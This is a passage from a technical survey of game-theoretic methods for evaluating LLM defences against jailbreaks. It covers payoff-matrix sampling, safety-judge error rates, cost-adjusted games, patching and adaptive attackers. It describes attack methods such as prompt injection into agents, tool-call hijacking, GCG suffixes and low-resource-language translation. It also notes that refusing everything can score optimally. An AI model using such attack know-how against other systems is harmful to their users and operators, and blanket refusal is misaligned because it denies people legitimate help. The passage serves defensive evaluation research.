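Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule that uses only descriptions and past results can miss a strong attack in this way. They first run the rule on a game in which the second attack really is as weak as the first, and find an attack that the rule never tests. They then replace that attack with a strong one that has the same description. The rule receives the same information as before, so it makes the same choices and never tests the strong attack. More trials of the other attacks don't help, and neither do uncertainty estimates, since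 they come from the same descriptions and results.

The theorem claims this for every budget smaller than the full matrix, but its proof adds attacks to the list, if necessary, until at least one goes untested. If the list is fixed, an evaluator can also avoid the trap without randomness by measuring every attack against the defences in the current mixture, which reveals a strong attack whatever its description suggests. The repeated procedure above does this.

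Random choices guarantee only that the evaluator finds the trap eventually. If each round of a 14×14 game allows ten measurements and 15% of them are random, there is about a 10% chance per round that a random measurement tests a particular attack. In the experiments, dropping the random choices made little difference, but those games contained no deliberate traps.

### What the experiments found

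The main test ran the PSRO loop for 12 rounds, during which each side's list grew from three to 14 strategies. Each round allowed new measurements for 5% of the matrix, with four simulator runs per entry. Lanier and colleagues repeated this with 16 random seeds on two 21×21 games. In the first, each strategy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs, and its description reveals that quality. The second is a version of Colonel Blotto in which two players divide five soldiers among three battlefields.

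One rival was minimum-regret-first search, a method from 2008. According to Wellman and colleagues, the search tracks the largest known gain to a player from switching away from each pair it has measured. It picks the pair where this gain is smallest and measures a switch it hasn't tried yet. The table gives the average exploitability at the end.

| Method | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
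|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random entries, average value elsewhere | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Measuring every entry | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

RWPS beat the older search on both games by a statistically significant margin. In the hidden-quality game, it did about as well as measuring every entry, with a third of the runs. In Blotto, where the mixtures use about 12 strategies per side and 360 of the 441 entries matter, measuring every entry was clearly better.

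Replacing the average value with the networks' predictions, while still choosing entries at random, accounted for 62% of the improvement over the random baseline on both games, and the scoring rule accounted for the other 38%.

Two further tests used simulated computer networks. In the Agentic Network Security Game, which Lanier and colleagues built for the paper, the network consists of language-model agents. The attacker can use prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent reads so that it pursues the attacker's goal alongside its ordinary task. The attacker can also hijack a tool call, which does more damage but is easier to detect. Subverted agents can infect others. The defender can audit an agent, give it a new prompt, reset it or cut it off, but audits are unreliable, and the attacker can't see which agents the defender has reset.

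The test started with six strategies per side and all 36 payoffs known, then added one strategy to each side, leaving 13 unknown entries. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after measuring one of them, but needed four when it used the same predictions and chose entries at random. This is the clearest evidence that the scoring rule helps, but the evaluator knew 73% of the matrix at the start. The neural networks predicted the missing payoffs worse than a plain average would have, so Lanier and colleagues used a simpler model based on how well each strategy does overall. In CyGym, an older simulator without language models, random choices did almost as well as the scoring rule. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, the noise was larger than the differences between payoffs, and every method that measured anything did about equally well.

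Minimum-regret-first search, the older method, does better than RWPS when there is little to learn from. In the first round of the hidden-quality game, before RWPS had any past measurements, its exploitability was 0.262, compared with 0.180 for the older search. Lanier and colleagues also report that the older search is stronger on small budgets when the lists don't grow. When they replaced the descriptions in the hidden-quality game with random numbers, the older search finished slightly ahead, at 0.053 compared with 0.060 over five seeds, but the difference is within the noise. An evaluator who tests a fixed list of attacks once, and has no good way to describe them numerically, is in roughly this position and has little reason to prefer RWPS.

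### Pruning instead of predicting

Progressive sampling, which came last in the table, measures all the entries in rounds instead of predicting any, and stops measuring an entry once further trials can't matter. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues proposed a version that drops pairs once the data show, with high confidence, that they can't be part of an equilibrium. This version can drop fewer pairs when the players may mix, because a pair that is a poor choice on its own can still affect a mixture's payoff.

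If sampling of an entry stops early, its estimate keeps whatever error it had at that point. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald (2022), in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, showed that a pruning rule from 2020 didn't account for this. In their counterexample, a player has two strategies worth 2 and 1. The rule stops sampling the worse one while its estimate is still 1.45, then refines the other's estimate to 1.8. The worse strategy then passes as nearly optimal because it appears to be only 0.35 behind, when it is actually 1 behind. Their corrected rule for mixed strategies, PS-REG-M, keeps measuring an entry until the player's regret there is large compared with the remaining error. On random 40×40 zero-sum games with a small target error, it used over 40% fewer samples than a method that stops only when an estimate is accurate enough.

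Such savings start only at large budgets. The published schedule for an earlier member of this family begins with 294 samples per entry, while the 5% budget above allowed ten entries in a whole round. The methods therefore measured nothing useful and fell back on what they already had, so their poor results in the table reflect the budget more than the idea behind them. In a separate test with four seeds on fixed 21×21 games, PS-REG-M dropped no entries until the budget reached 100 times the size of the matrix, and even then it dropped only 0.5% of them in one game and 6.1% in the other. At that budget it performed about as well as RWPS. PS-REG-M also gives a stronger guarantee, because it covers any saddle point the evaluator later computes from the estimated matrix, while the certificate from Lanier and colleagues covers only the pair of mixtures their method returned.

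## What if the judge is wrong or the game is not zero-sum?

The regret theorems still hold when the judge's errors average out to zero, but if the judge consistently misses a certain kind of successful attack, running more trials won't fix this. The game is also not exactly zero-sum, because real operators care about refusals and cost, and real attackers care about effort.

### A judge that errs equally everywhere

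Suppose the judge detects true successes at rate s and raises false alarms on failed attacks at rate f, with the same two rates for every pair of defence and attack. If an attack's true success rate is θ, the expected recorded rate, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

The judge turns each payoff A_ij into 1 − s + (s − f)A_ij. If s is greater than f, this scales every entry by the same positive factor and adds the same constant. Comparisons between strategies stay the same, so the saddle-point strategies don't change.

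The value does change. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.02, the true success rate of 0.30 at the saddle point of the running example is measured as 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.224. The operator would deploy the right mixture but report that it stops 78% of attempts when it actually stops 70%. The same judge overstates success rates below about 6%, because false alarms then outnumber missed successes.

Regret measured on the recorded outcomes is also 0.68 times the true regret, so a bound proved on those outcomes is about 1.5 times larger when converted to true attacks. With a √T bound, the evaluator needs about 2.2 times as many trials to reach the same accuracy.

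### A judge that errs more on some attacks

Now suppose the judge catches every success with attack 1 but only half of the successes with attack 2, and never raises a false alarm. The recorded matrix is:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 (true payoff 0.5) |
| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 (true payoff 0.8) |

The recorded game's saddle point uses defence 1 two thirds of the time and has a value of 0.80. On the real system, that mixture stops 80% of attempts with attack 1 but only 60% with attack 2. An attacker who knows this gains an average of 0.10 extra successful attacks per trial, or 1,000 in 10,000 trials. A learning algorithm can have sublinear regret on the recorded game and still lose at this constant rate on the true one, just as it would with a biased proxy.

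A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The recorded rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

Attacks that make more attempts can also have higher false alarm rates, even if the judge's error rate per response is the same for every attack. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and one flag is enough to count an attack as successful, an attack that draws 50 harmless responses has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of being wrongly counted as successful, assuming the errors are independent. The chance is 2% for an attack that draws one harmless response.

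### How accurate are the judges in use?

Several papers from 2026 measured these errors. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to identical outputs from two older Llama models. For 1,040 of the outputs they also had human labels. These outputs came from GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. The human labels marked 48 outputs as successes, and the published counts imply the following rates for four of the judges:

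| Judge | True successes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 94% | 2.0% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% |

The rates also varied between models. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3, mostly because it missed misinformation such as fake reviews. These misses made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation made it look less safe by flagging many of its refusals to explain bomb-making. The human labels showed little difference between the models. One person labelled everything, so these rates measure agreement with a single written standard of harm.

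Judges can disagree even more about attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of the eight (96.0%) when the judge looked for refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of 50 responses merely translated the request back into English. An attacker's algorithm that relied on the first judge would have used most of its attempts on an attack that rarely works.

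The worst results for judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. In one comparison of attacks, an attack that samples many variations of a prompt had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

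But people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily, so accuracy over all outputs would be better than a coin toss. People agreed with the flag in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the shares of harmful and harmless outputs.) The paper's correction multiplies the recorded success rate by the share of flags that are right, which leaves sθ. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed successes, so the corrected rates are too low if the judge misses any.

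### When two success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, some pairs of success rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements of those quantities are valid.

Studies often break the first condition by giving one attack more attempts than another. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request led one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points. When they changed the number of responses and the search procedure to give each attack at most five attempts, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unaltered requests, at a setting that makes responses highly random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same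 model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts.

The second condition can fail before any judging happens, if the requests aren't harmful. One test set had ten requests for political content that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many studies don't define harm at all. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only five developed their own.

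Every column in a payoff matrix should allow the same number of attempts, or an amount of effort the evaluator has chosen to treat as equal. Every cell should use the same written standard.

### Correcting the table with human labels

If the evaluator knows s and f, it can undo the judge's errors:

true rate = (recorded rate − f)/(s − f).

For the judge above, (0.224 − 0.02)/0.68 gives back 0.30. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f from outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting variance. With n judged trials, a recorded rate of r, and human labels for m₁ successes and m₀ failures, it is approximately

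[r(1 − r)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀]/(s − f)².

A weaker judge increases the variance because s − f is in the denominator. Halving s − f roughly quadruples the variance. Judging more trials reduces only the first term, so beyond some point, reducing the variance further requires more human labels.

Suppose the judge scores 4,800 trials and people label another 333, of which about 100 are successes. The 95% margin on the corrected rate is ±0.047. Using only the human labels, the margin would be ±0.049, so the judge's scores barely narrow it. With a perfect judge, the margin would be ±0.013.

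Prediction-powered inference is another correction that makes better use of the same labels. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled outputs, much as Ji and colleagues correct a proxy's bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples this method always has a smaller variance than the first correction. Their formula gives a margin of ±0.036 in this example. However, Lee and colleagues show that the method can become biased if the share of successes differs between the labelled and judged outputs. The first correction avoids this bias as long as s and f stay the same.

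With 333 labels for each cell, a 20×20 matrix would need about 133,000. Estimating s and f once and using them for every cell would take fewer labels, but it can't correct a misplaced saddle point. A shared correction rescales and shifts all entries of the recorded matrix in the same way, which does not change its saddle-point strategies. In the example where the judge misses half of the successes with attack 2, the defender would still use defence 1 two thirds of the time.

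Correcting two models' scores with the same set of judge error rates can also make the comparison between them worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's s − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one case, the comparison with a shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model. In simulations where s − f differed enough between the models, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw scores did.

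An evaluator who only wants to certify one mixture needs far fewer labels, because only 20 rates are unknown. False alarms can't invalidate the certificate, because they only raise the recorded rate. That rate is at least sθ, so the true rate is at most the recorded rate divided by s. If the judge detects at least 70% of successes with every attack, a recorded rate of 0.224 means a true rate of at most 0.32, before allowing for sampling error. The evaluator therefore has to establish a minimum detection rate for each attack. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a related test, which estimates both error rates from a small labelled set and limits the probability of certifying a system that doesn't meet the standard.

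### Certificates for the judge itself

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, prove bounds on how often a safety judge is wrong. They fine-tune an existing judge on labelled examples and compress the resulting change. PAC-Bayes theory then bounds the judge's error on new examples by its error on the labelled ones plus a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the change. The method is appealing because it uses the same labels to train the judge and to compute the bound.

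The smallest fine-tuning changes took up 80 bits. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, this kind of change gave bounds between 17% and 23% on the judge's error, with 95% confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning changes took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits and gave vacuous bounds.

The penalty matters more with fewer labels. On the smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, the lowest error rate the formula can certify for an 80-bit change is about 8%, even if the judge makes no mistakes. A fixed judge that made no mistakes on 792 fresh examples would have a bound of about 0.4%, but those labels couldn't also have been used for training.

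The larger difficulty for a game is that the certificate covers only the judge's average error. A bound of 17% ensures that the overall recorded success rate is within 17 percentage points of the true one. But if 20 attacks each contribute 5% of the outputs, the judge could be wrong about every output from three of them and still meet this bound. The evaluator would need a separate certificate for each attack. The guarantee also requires the model, its settings and the distribution of prompts to stay the same, but an adaptive attacker changes the prompts.

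### Costs that leave the game solvable

Even with a perfect judge, a table of stopped attacks leaves out much of what each side wants, most obviously usefulness. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that in a game scored only on malicious requests, a defender can play optimally by refusing everything. In the running example, this strategy would add a row of 1s and raise the game's value to 1.

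The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each defence's row. If the operator considers refusing everything as bad as letting through 0.4 attacks per trial, that row becomes 0.6 and the operator has no reason to use it unless the penalty drops below 0.3. The attack trials don't measure this penalty, so the evaluator has to test for refusals separately on harmless requests.

Average scores can also hide failures. The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns only the average reward for the responses to a prompt, so, as *MAGIC* points out, some responses can be unsafe if others score high enough to offset them. A payoff matrix of success probabilities counts these failures directly.

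Attackers also have costs, such as the time to write a long conversation. Let cᵢ be the defender's cost of using defence i and eⱼ the attacker's cost of using attack j. The defender's payoff is then A_ij − cᵢ and the attacker's is −A_ij − eⱼ. The payoffs don't add up to zero, but the game still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

Adding eⱼ to the defender's payoff shifts every entry in a column by the same amount. The defender doesn't choose the column, so its preferences between defences stay the same. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) gives this as a well-known lemma. Adding cᵢ to the attacker's payoff leaves the attacker's preferences unchanged for the same reason. The two payoffs are now A_ij − cᵢ + eⱼ and its negative. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial defined the general class of such games in 1978 and called them strategically zero-sum, as *Rank Reduction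 in Bimatrix Games* (2019) recounts.

This equivalence usually breaks if costs depend on the pair, or if harm and motive don't match, for example when the attack that does the most damage to users is the one attackers value least. The game may then have several equilibria with different payoffs. The self-play guarantee also fails, because its proof needs the two sides' payoffs to cancel, and they don't with two unrelated payoff matrices. Low regret on both sides then no longer shows that the average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

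### The guarantee survives, the forecast doesn't

A defender's maximin guarantee depends only on the defender's own payoffs, so attackers can't push the defender below it, whatever they want. The regret bounds of O'Donoghue and colleagues also hold against any opponent, so a defender can run the same algorithm on its own payoffs, including costs, after rescaling them.

Suppose each attempt at attack 2 takes effort that the attacker values at 0.1 of a success, and attack 1 takes none. The defender uses its old mixture of (1/3, 2/3), against which both attacks succeed 30% of the time. Attackers will use only attack 1, since it works equally often and takes no effort, rather than dividing their attempts evenly as the zero-sum analysis predicts. The defender still stops 70% of attempts, as guaranteed, but an evaluator who planned on getting equal data about both attacks will get none about attack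 2.

A defender who knows how much effort each attack takes can do better than the zero-sum mixture. If it uses defence 1 slightly less than half of the time, attackers who know the odds still prefer attack 1, and the defender stops almost 75% of attempts. But if the defender has overestimated the effort for attack 2, and it is as easy as attack 1, attackers will switch to it and the defender will stop only about 65%. The defender can use the zero-sum mixture without estimating the attackers' effort.

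Researchers have studied this kind of commitment in security games, where a defender guards a set of targets, an attacker picks one, and the two may value the targets differently. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a condition on how the defender can assign its guards, the best strategy to commit to publicly is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it. This often fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an attacker can in red-teaming by trying several jailbreaks at once.

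### The case for training without a zero-sum game

The choice of payoffs also affects how developers train models against attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends zero-sum rewards as a way to stabilise training, but *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards make the attacker's task too easy. In that paper, the defender should answer harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which does neither, and the defender doesn't learn to resist real attacks.

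AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. Neither side gets a reward for gibberish. The attacker and defender are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one.

The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method of Liu and colleagues, on the model Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns give attack success rates. HarmBench and WildJailbreak supply fixed attack prompts, while PAIR and GCG adapt their prompts to the model.

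| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |

AdvGame did much better against readable attacks, which it trains for, and slightly worse against GCG's nonsense strings. It also kept most of the model's general ability. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 25.0% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how badly refusals affect the operator.

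These results don't show that the non-zero-sum rewards caused the gain, because Paulus and colleagues changed several things at once and no variant in their main comparison restores zero-sum rewards while keeping the other changes. When they stopped generating the training examples from a running average of the models' recent versions, the success rates rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. This variant kept the new rewards, yet both rates are worse than Self-RedTeam's. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam uses a similar training algorithm but has separate models and the new rewards. It had success rates of 14.9% and 22.3%, which suggests that those two changes together bring some benefit.

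An evaluator's payoff matrix avoids the gibberish problem if it counts a trial as a success only when the attacker gets harmful help. Gibberish then counts as a stopped attack, and the attacker gains nothing from causing it. The problem returns if the judge only checks for refusal phrases, because gibberish contains none and is therefore scored as a success.

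## Do the guarantees hold when the model is patched and attackers change?

Even with a perfect judge and a zero-sum game, the theorems assume that every entry of the payoff matrix stays the same across all trials. That assumption fails whenever operators retrain a model or retune a filter, or attackers get better at an attack they already use.

After a patch, old data can mislead a defender for a long time. Suppose attackers use only attack 2 in the running example, with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), and 10,000 trials have shown that defence 2 stops 80% of attempts. A patch then accidentally weakens defence 2 to 30%. A defender who relies on the average over all trials keeps using defence 2 until that average falls to the 50% of defence 1. This takes another 15,000 trials and lets through 3,000 more attacks than defence 1 would have. If a patch strengthens a defence instead, old data can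 mislead the defender for even longer, because the defender has little reason to retry a defence with a poor record.

### Restarting at each patch

If the developer announces its patches, the operator can discard the old data and restart the learner each time. The usual bound then holds within each version of the model. Suppose there are n versions, live for T₁, …, T_n trials. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

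√(mkT₁) + … + √(mkT_n) ≤ √(n·mkT),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when all versions last equally long. The benchmark in each trial is the value of the version that was live at the time. Restarting therefore multiplies the bound by √n, and the operator needs n times as many trials for the same average loss.

The table works this out for a million trials, using the corrected UCB bound for yes/no outcomes and the explicit bound for Tsallis-INF.

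| Bound on the loss per trial | No patches | 12 equal versions |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, 2×2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| UCB, 20×20 | 0.33 | 1.06 (vacuous) |
| Tsallis-INF, 20 defences | 0.018 | 0.062 |

Restarts do more harm to algorithms with logarithmic regret. Zhang's algorithm, for example, chooses its actions by coin toss for roughly the first 10,000 trials of any 2×2 game, and it would do so again after every patch.

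Many patches don't require a full restart. A patch that retunes one filter may change only that defence's row, so the operator can keep its data on the others. The UCB proof by O'Donoghue and colleagues then still works if mk is replaced by N, the number of separate averages the algorithm starts during the whole run. This follows from their proof but is not a published theorem. Eleven single-row patches to a 20×20 matrix give N = 400 + 11 × 20 = 620, and the bound is 0.42 per trial instead of 1.06. If the developer retrains the underlying model, every row changes and the bound is no lower than with a full restart.

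### Patches nobody announces

An operator who builds on another company's model may not know when that model changes. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues give a bandit algorithm for the extreme case, where the payoff matrix can change arbitrarily in every trial. The algorithm bounds joint saddle-point regret, so one decision maker must choose for both sides. They also prove that it can't keep both sides' individual regrets small at the same time.

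The algorithm estimates the whole payoff matrix from each outcome. Like Exp3, it divides the observed payoff by the probability of the actions played, and it puts zeros in all the other cells. This keeps the estimates correct on average but can make them huge. The algorithm then adds up all the estimates so far and plays the saddle point of the sum, with a penalty that prevents abrupt changes in the mixtures. To limit the size of the estimates, it gives every action a probability of at least T^(−1/6), where T is the number of trials. With 20 actions per side, this setting can't be used for tests shorter than 64 million trials, because the minimum probabilities would add up to more than 1.

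The paper's introduction gives the regret as order d^(5/3)·T^(5/6) for d actions per side. This is less than T only if T exceeds d¹⁰, which for 20 actions is about 10¹³ trials, ignoring constants. At a million trials a day, that would take about 28,000 years. The formal theorem has the factor (d₁ + d₂) log T in place of d^(5/3), but adding up the terms in its proof gives a similar threshold of about 2 × 10¹³ trials.

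This figure is large because of the target and the assumption of arbitrary change. An operator who faces a few unannounced patches and cares only about its own losses can do far better with EXP3.S, a 2002 variant of Exp3 that keeps every defence's weight high enough to recover. Its regret bound compares the defender with the best sequence of defences that changes only a few times. A sequence that changes at each patch can earn at least the game's value for each version, so the bound also covers Nash regret. With the constant used for this algorithm in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012), the bound for 20 defences, 12 versions and a million trials is about 0.17 per trial. That is 2.7 times the bound for Tsallis-INF with restarts, but the operator needs only a rough count of the patches, not their timing.

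### Bounds that depend on how much changes

Zhang and colleagues compare play with the value of each trial's matrix, and their algorithm does better when the game changes less. It runs several copies of a learner with different step sizes, and another learner sets each copy's weight. Copies with large steps adapt to sudden changes, while those with small steps do well when the game changes little.

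If both sides use it, their regret depends on the total distance the saddle point moves and on the sum of the squared changes in the matrix. Each patch adds at most a fixed amount to either quantity. With n patches, the regret is therefore of order n, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the game, regardless of how long each version lasts. By comparison, restarting a bandit algorithm gives regret of order √(nT).

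The difference comes from the feedback. In their model, each player learns after every trial exactly how well each of its actions would have done against the opponent's mixture. To approximate this feedback, an operator would have to run the current mix of attacks against every defence many times before the next trial. If only the defender uses the algorithm, the defender's external regret is still of order √T against any opponent, but the defender needs the same feedback.

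The saddle point can also move a long way when the payoffs barely change. Suppose defence 1 stops 70% of every attack and defence 2 stops 71%. A patch that raises defence 1 to 72% moves the saddle point from always using defence 2 to always using defence 1, although an operator who kept using defence 2 would lose only 0.01 per trial. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, avoid this problem by measuring how far approximate saddle points move. They study optimistic gradient descent, which shifts each player's mixture towards the actions that just did well and uses the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next. If the approximate saddle points and the matrix change slowly enough, the players are close to a saddle point in almost every trial, not just on average.

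Meng and Liu assume full information, with the entire payoff function revealed after each trial. Under that assumption, their bound on the total duality gap is on the order of the summed changes in the payoffs. Twelve patches that each move entries by at most 0.1 would contribute at most 1.2. We should expect a small gap, because a player who sees the exact matrix after every trial has nothing left to learn until the next patch. Another version of their algorithm accepts a forecast of the next game, and its bound depends on the forecast's error instead of the size of the change. An evaluator who had tested a release before its launch could supply such a forecast.

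### Giving old trials less weight

A total over the whole test can hide poor performance today. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which one player's best strategy is 1 for the first half of the test and −1 for the second. A method that optimises over all past trials ends at 0, only halfway to the right answer, although its regret grows only as log T. Their July 2026 paper proposes the measure

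Σₜ ρ^(T−t) · (xₜ\*ᵀAₜyₜ − xₜᵀAₜyₜ\*),

where (xₜ\*, yₜ\*) is the saddle point in trial t and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.99, a trial from 500 trials ago has less than 1% of the weight of the current one. After an isolated patch, their bound jumps and then shrinks geometrically. It approaches zero if the saddle point moves less and less from trial to trial.

This measure has the same drawbacks as the static duality gap. The proofs don't cover matrix games, and in the running example the regret is zero however badly either side plays. Discounting old trials is still sensible, but an evaluator would have to apply it to another measure, such as the full duality gap.

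| Result | What the learner sees after each trial | Who must use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts, EXP3.S | One outcome (UCB also needs the attack) | Defender |
| Rivera Cardoso and colleagues | One outcome and both actions | Both sides, jointly |
| Zhang and colleagues, Anagnostides and colleagues | Payoff of each of its own actions | Both sides |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradients, or payoffs at nearby strategies | Both sides |
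| Meng and Liu | The entire payoff function | Both sides |

### When a different defence would have drawn different attacks

External regret holds the attacks fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari object that this describes an impossible situation, in which attackers react to one defence while the defender uses another. They propose policy regret, which compares the defender's payoff with what a single defence would have earned if the defender had used it from the start and attackers had reacted to it.

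Suppose that in each trial of the running example, attackers use whichever attack works best against the defence they met in the trial before. A defender who uses the mixture (1/3, 2/3) for 10,000 trials stops 7,000 attempts. Two thirds of the attempts use attack 1, and defence 1 would have stopped 7,667 of the total, so external regret is 667. But if the defender had always used defence 1, attackers would have stuck to attack 2 and defence 1 would have stopped only 5,000. The best single defence under these reactions is defence 2, with 6,000, so policy regret is −1,000. (A defender who knew the attackers' rule could alternate the defences and stop 8,500.)

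Low policy regret is impossible to guarantee against attackers who can react to any of the defender's past moves, however old. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the attacker reacts only to the defender's first move. If the defender starts with the defence it was most likely to choose, every later attack succeeds. Otherwise, every later attack fails. With two defences, the defender loses at least about half of all trials in expectation, while always using the other defence would have lost almost none. External regret is zero, because nothing the defender does after the first trial affects whether attacks succeed. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves a similar result for games with changing states, and shows that opponents whose way of reacting changes over time are also hard to learn against.

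If attackers react only to the last M trials, the defender can keep the same defence for a batch of more than M trials and give the learner the average result. With Exp3, policy regret over T trials is then of order T^(2/3), and no bandit algorithm can improve on that rate in general. For two defences and a million trials, the recommended batch is about 47 trials. The leading term of the bound is 0.04 per trial for M = 1 and reaches 1 at M = 46, but attackers who share jailbreaks online react to results from much further back than 46 trials.

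How much policy regret adds in practice depends on how abruptly attackers react. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible in general but are compatible when both sides use stable learning algorithms such as Exp3, whose mixtures change little when a few recent moves change. An automated red team running Exp3 would meet this stability condition, but a crowd that switches to a newly published jailbreak overnight would not. The paper's benchmark also changes only the defender's last M moves, with M much smaller than √T.

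Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, achieves √T policy regret against opponents with limited memory who react by a fixed rule, provided that a small change in the defender's policy changes their response only slightly. This condition excludes the most capable attackers, who always pick the most damaging attack. In the running example, such an attacker switches completely from attack 1 to attack 2 when the probability of defence 1 passes 1/3.

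### What a fixed matrix protects

Nash regret avoids these difficulties as long as the payoff matrix stays fixed, because its benchmark, T·V, doesn't depend on how attackers would have reacted to a different defender strategy. The UCB bound also holds against attackers who respond to the defender's current mixture, since its proof makes no assumption about how they choose their attacks. Their reactions affect only which cell of the matrix is observed next.

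Against attackers who always make the most damaging reply to the current mixture, Nash regret and policy regret are the same if the policy benchmark may also use mixtures, because no fixed mixture can then earn more than V per trial. Against other attackers, policy regret can be higher. For example, attackers might split their attempts evenly forever if they first meet defence 1, but use only attack 2 if they first meet defence 2. A defender who starts with defence 1 stops 70% of attempts whatever it does next, while always using defence 2 would have stopped 80%. Policy regret therefore grows by 0.1 per trial, while Nash regret stays at zero. The defender still gets the protection it was promised, but it has missed a chance to exploit how these attackers behave.

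That protection ends once attackers can change the matrix. Suppose they practise attack 1 against defence 2 until the defence stops only 30% of attempts instead of 60%. The value of the game falls from 0.70 to 0.63, and the old mixture now guarantees only 0.50. The defender can eventually raise this to 0.63 by restarting, but not to 0.70.

The defender may also have caused the fall in value by using defence 2 more, which gave attackers more practice. Comparing play with the value of each trial's matrix misses this, because the benchmark takes the weakened matrix as given, just as external regret takes the attacks as given. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both let the matrix depend on the players' past moves, but their benchmarks still use the matrices that actually occurred. In the extreme case, used in the impossibility proof, the defender's first move turns every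 entry into 0 or every entry into 1. From then on the defender has zero regret against the value of each matrix, even if every attack succeeds. Limiting the number of attempts per account slows attackers' practice and may help more here than a better learning algorithm.

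## What do the guarantees say about attacks nobody has listed?

Every bound so far concerns a finite list of attacks, and a single new attack can wipe out a guarantee that holds for the whole list. Suppose somebody discovers a third attack in the running example, which either defence stops only 30% of the time:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
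| Defence 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

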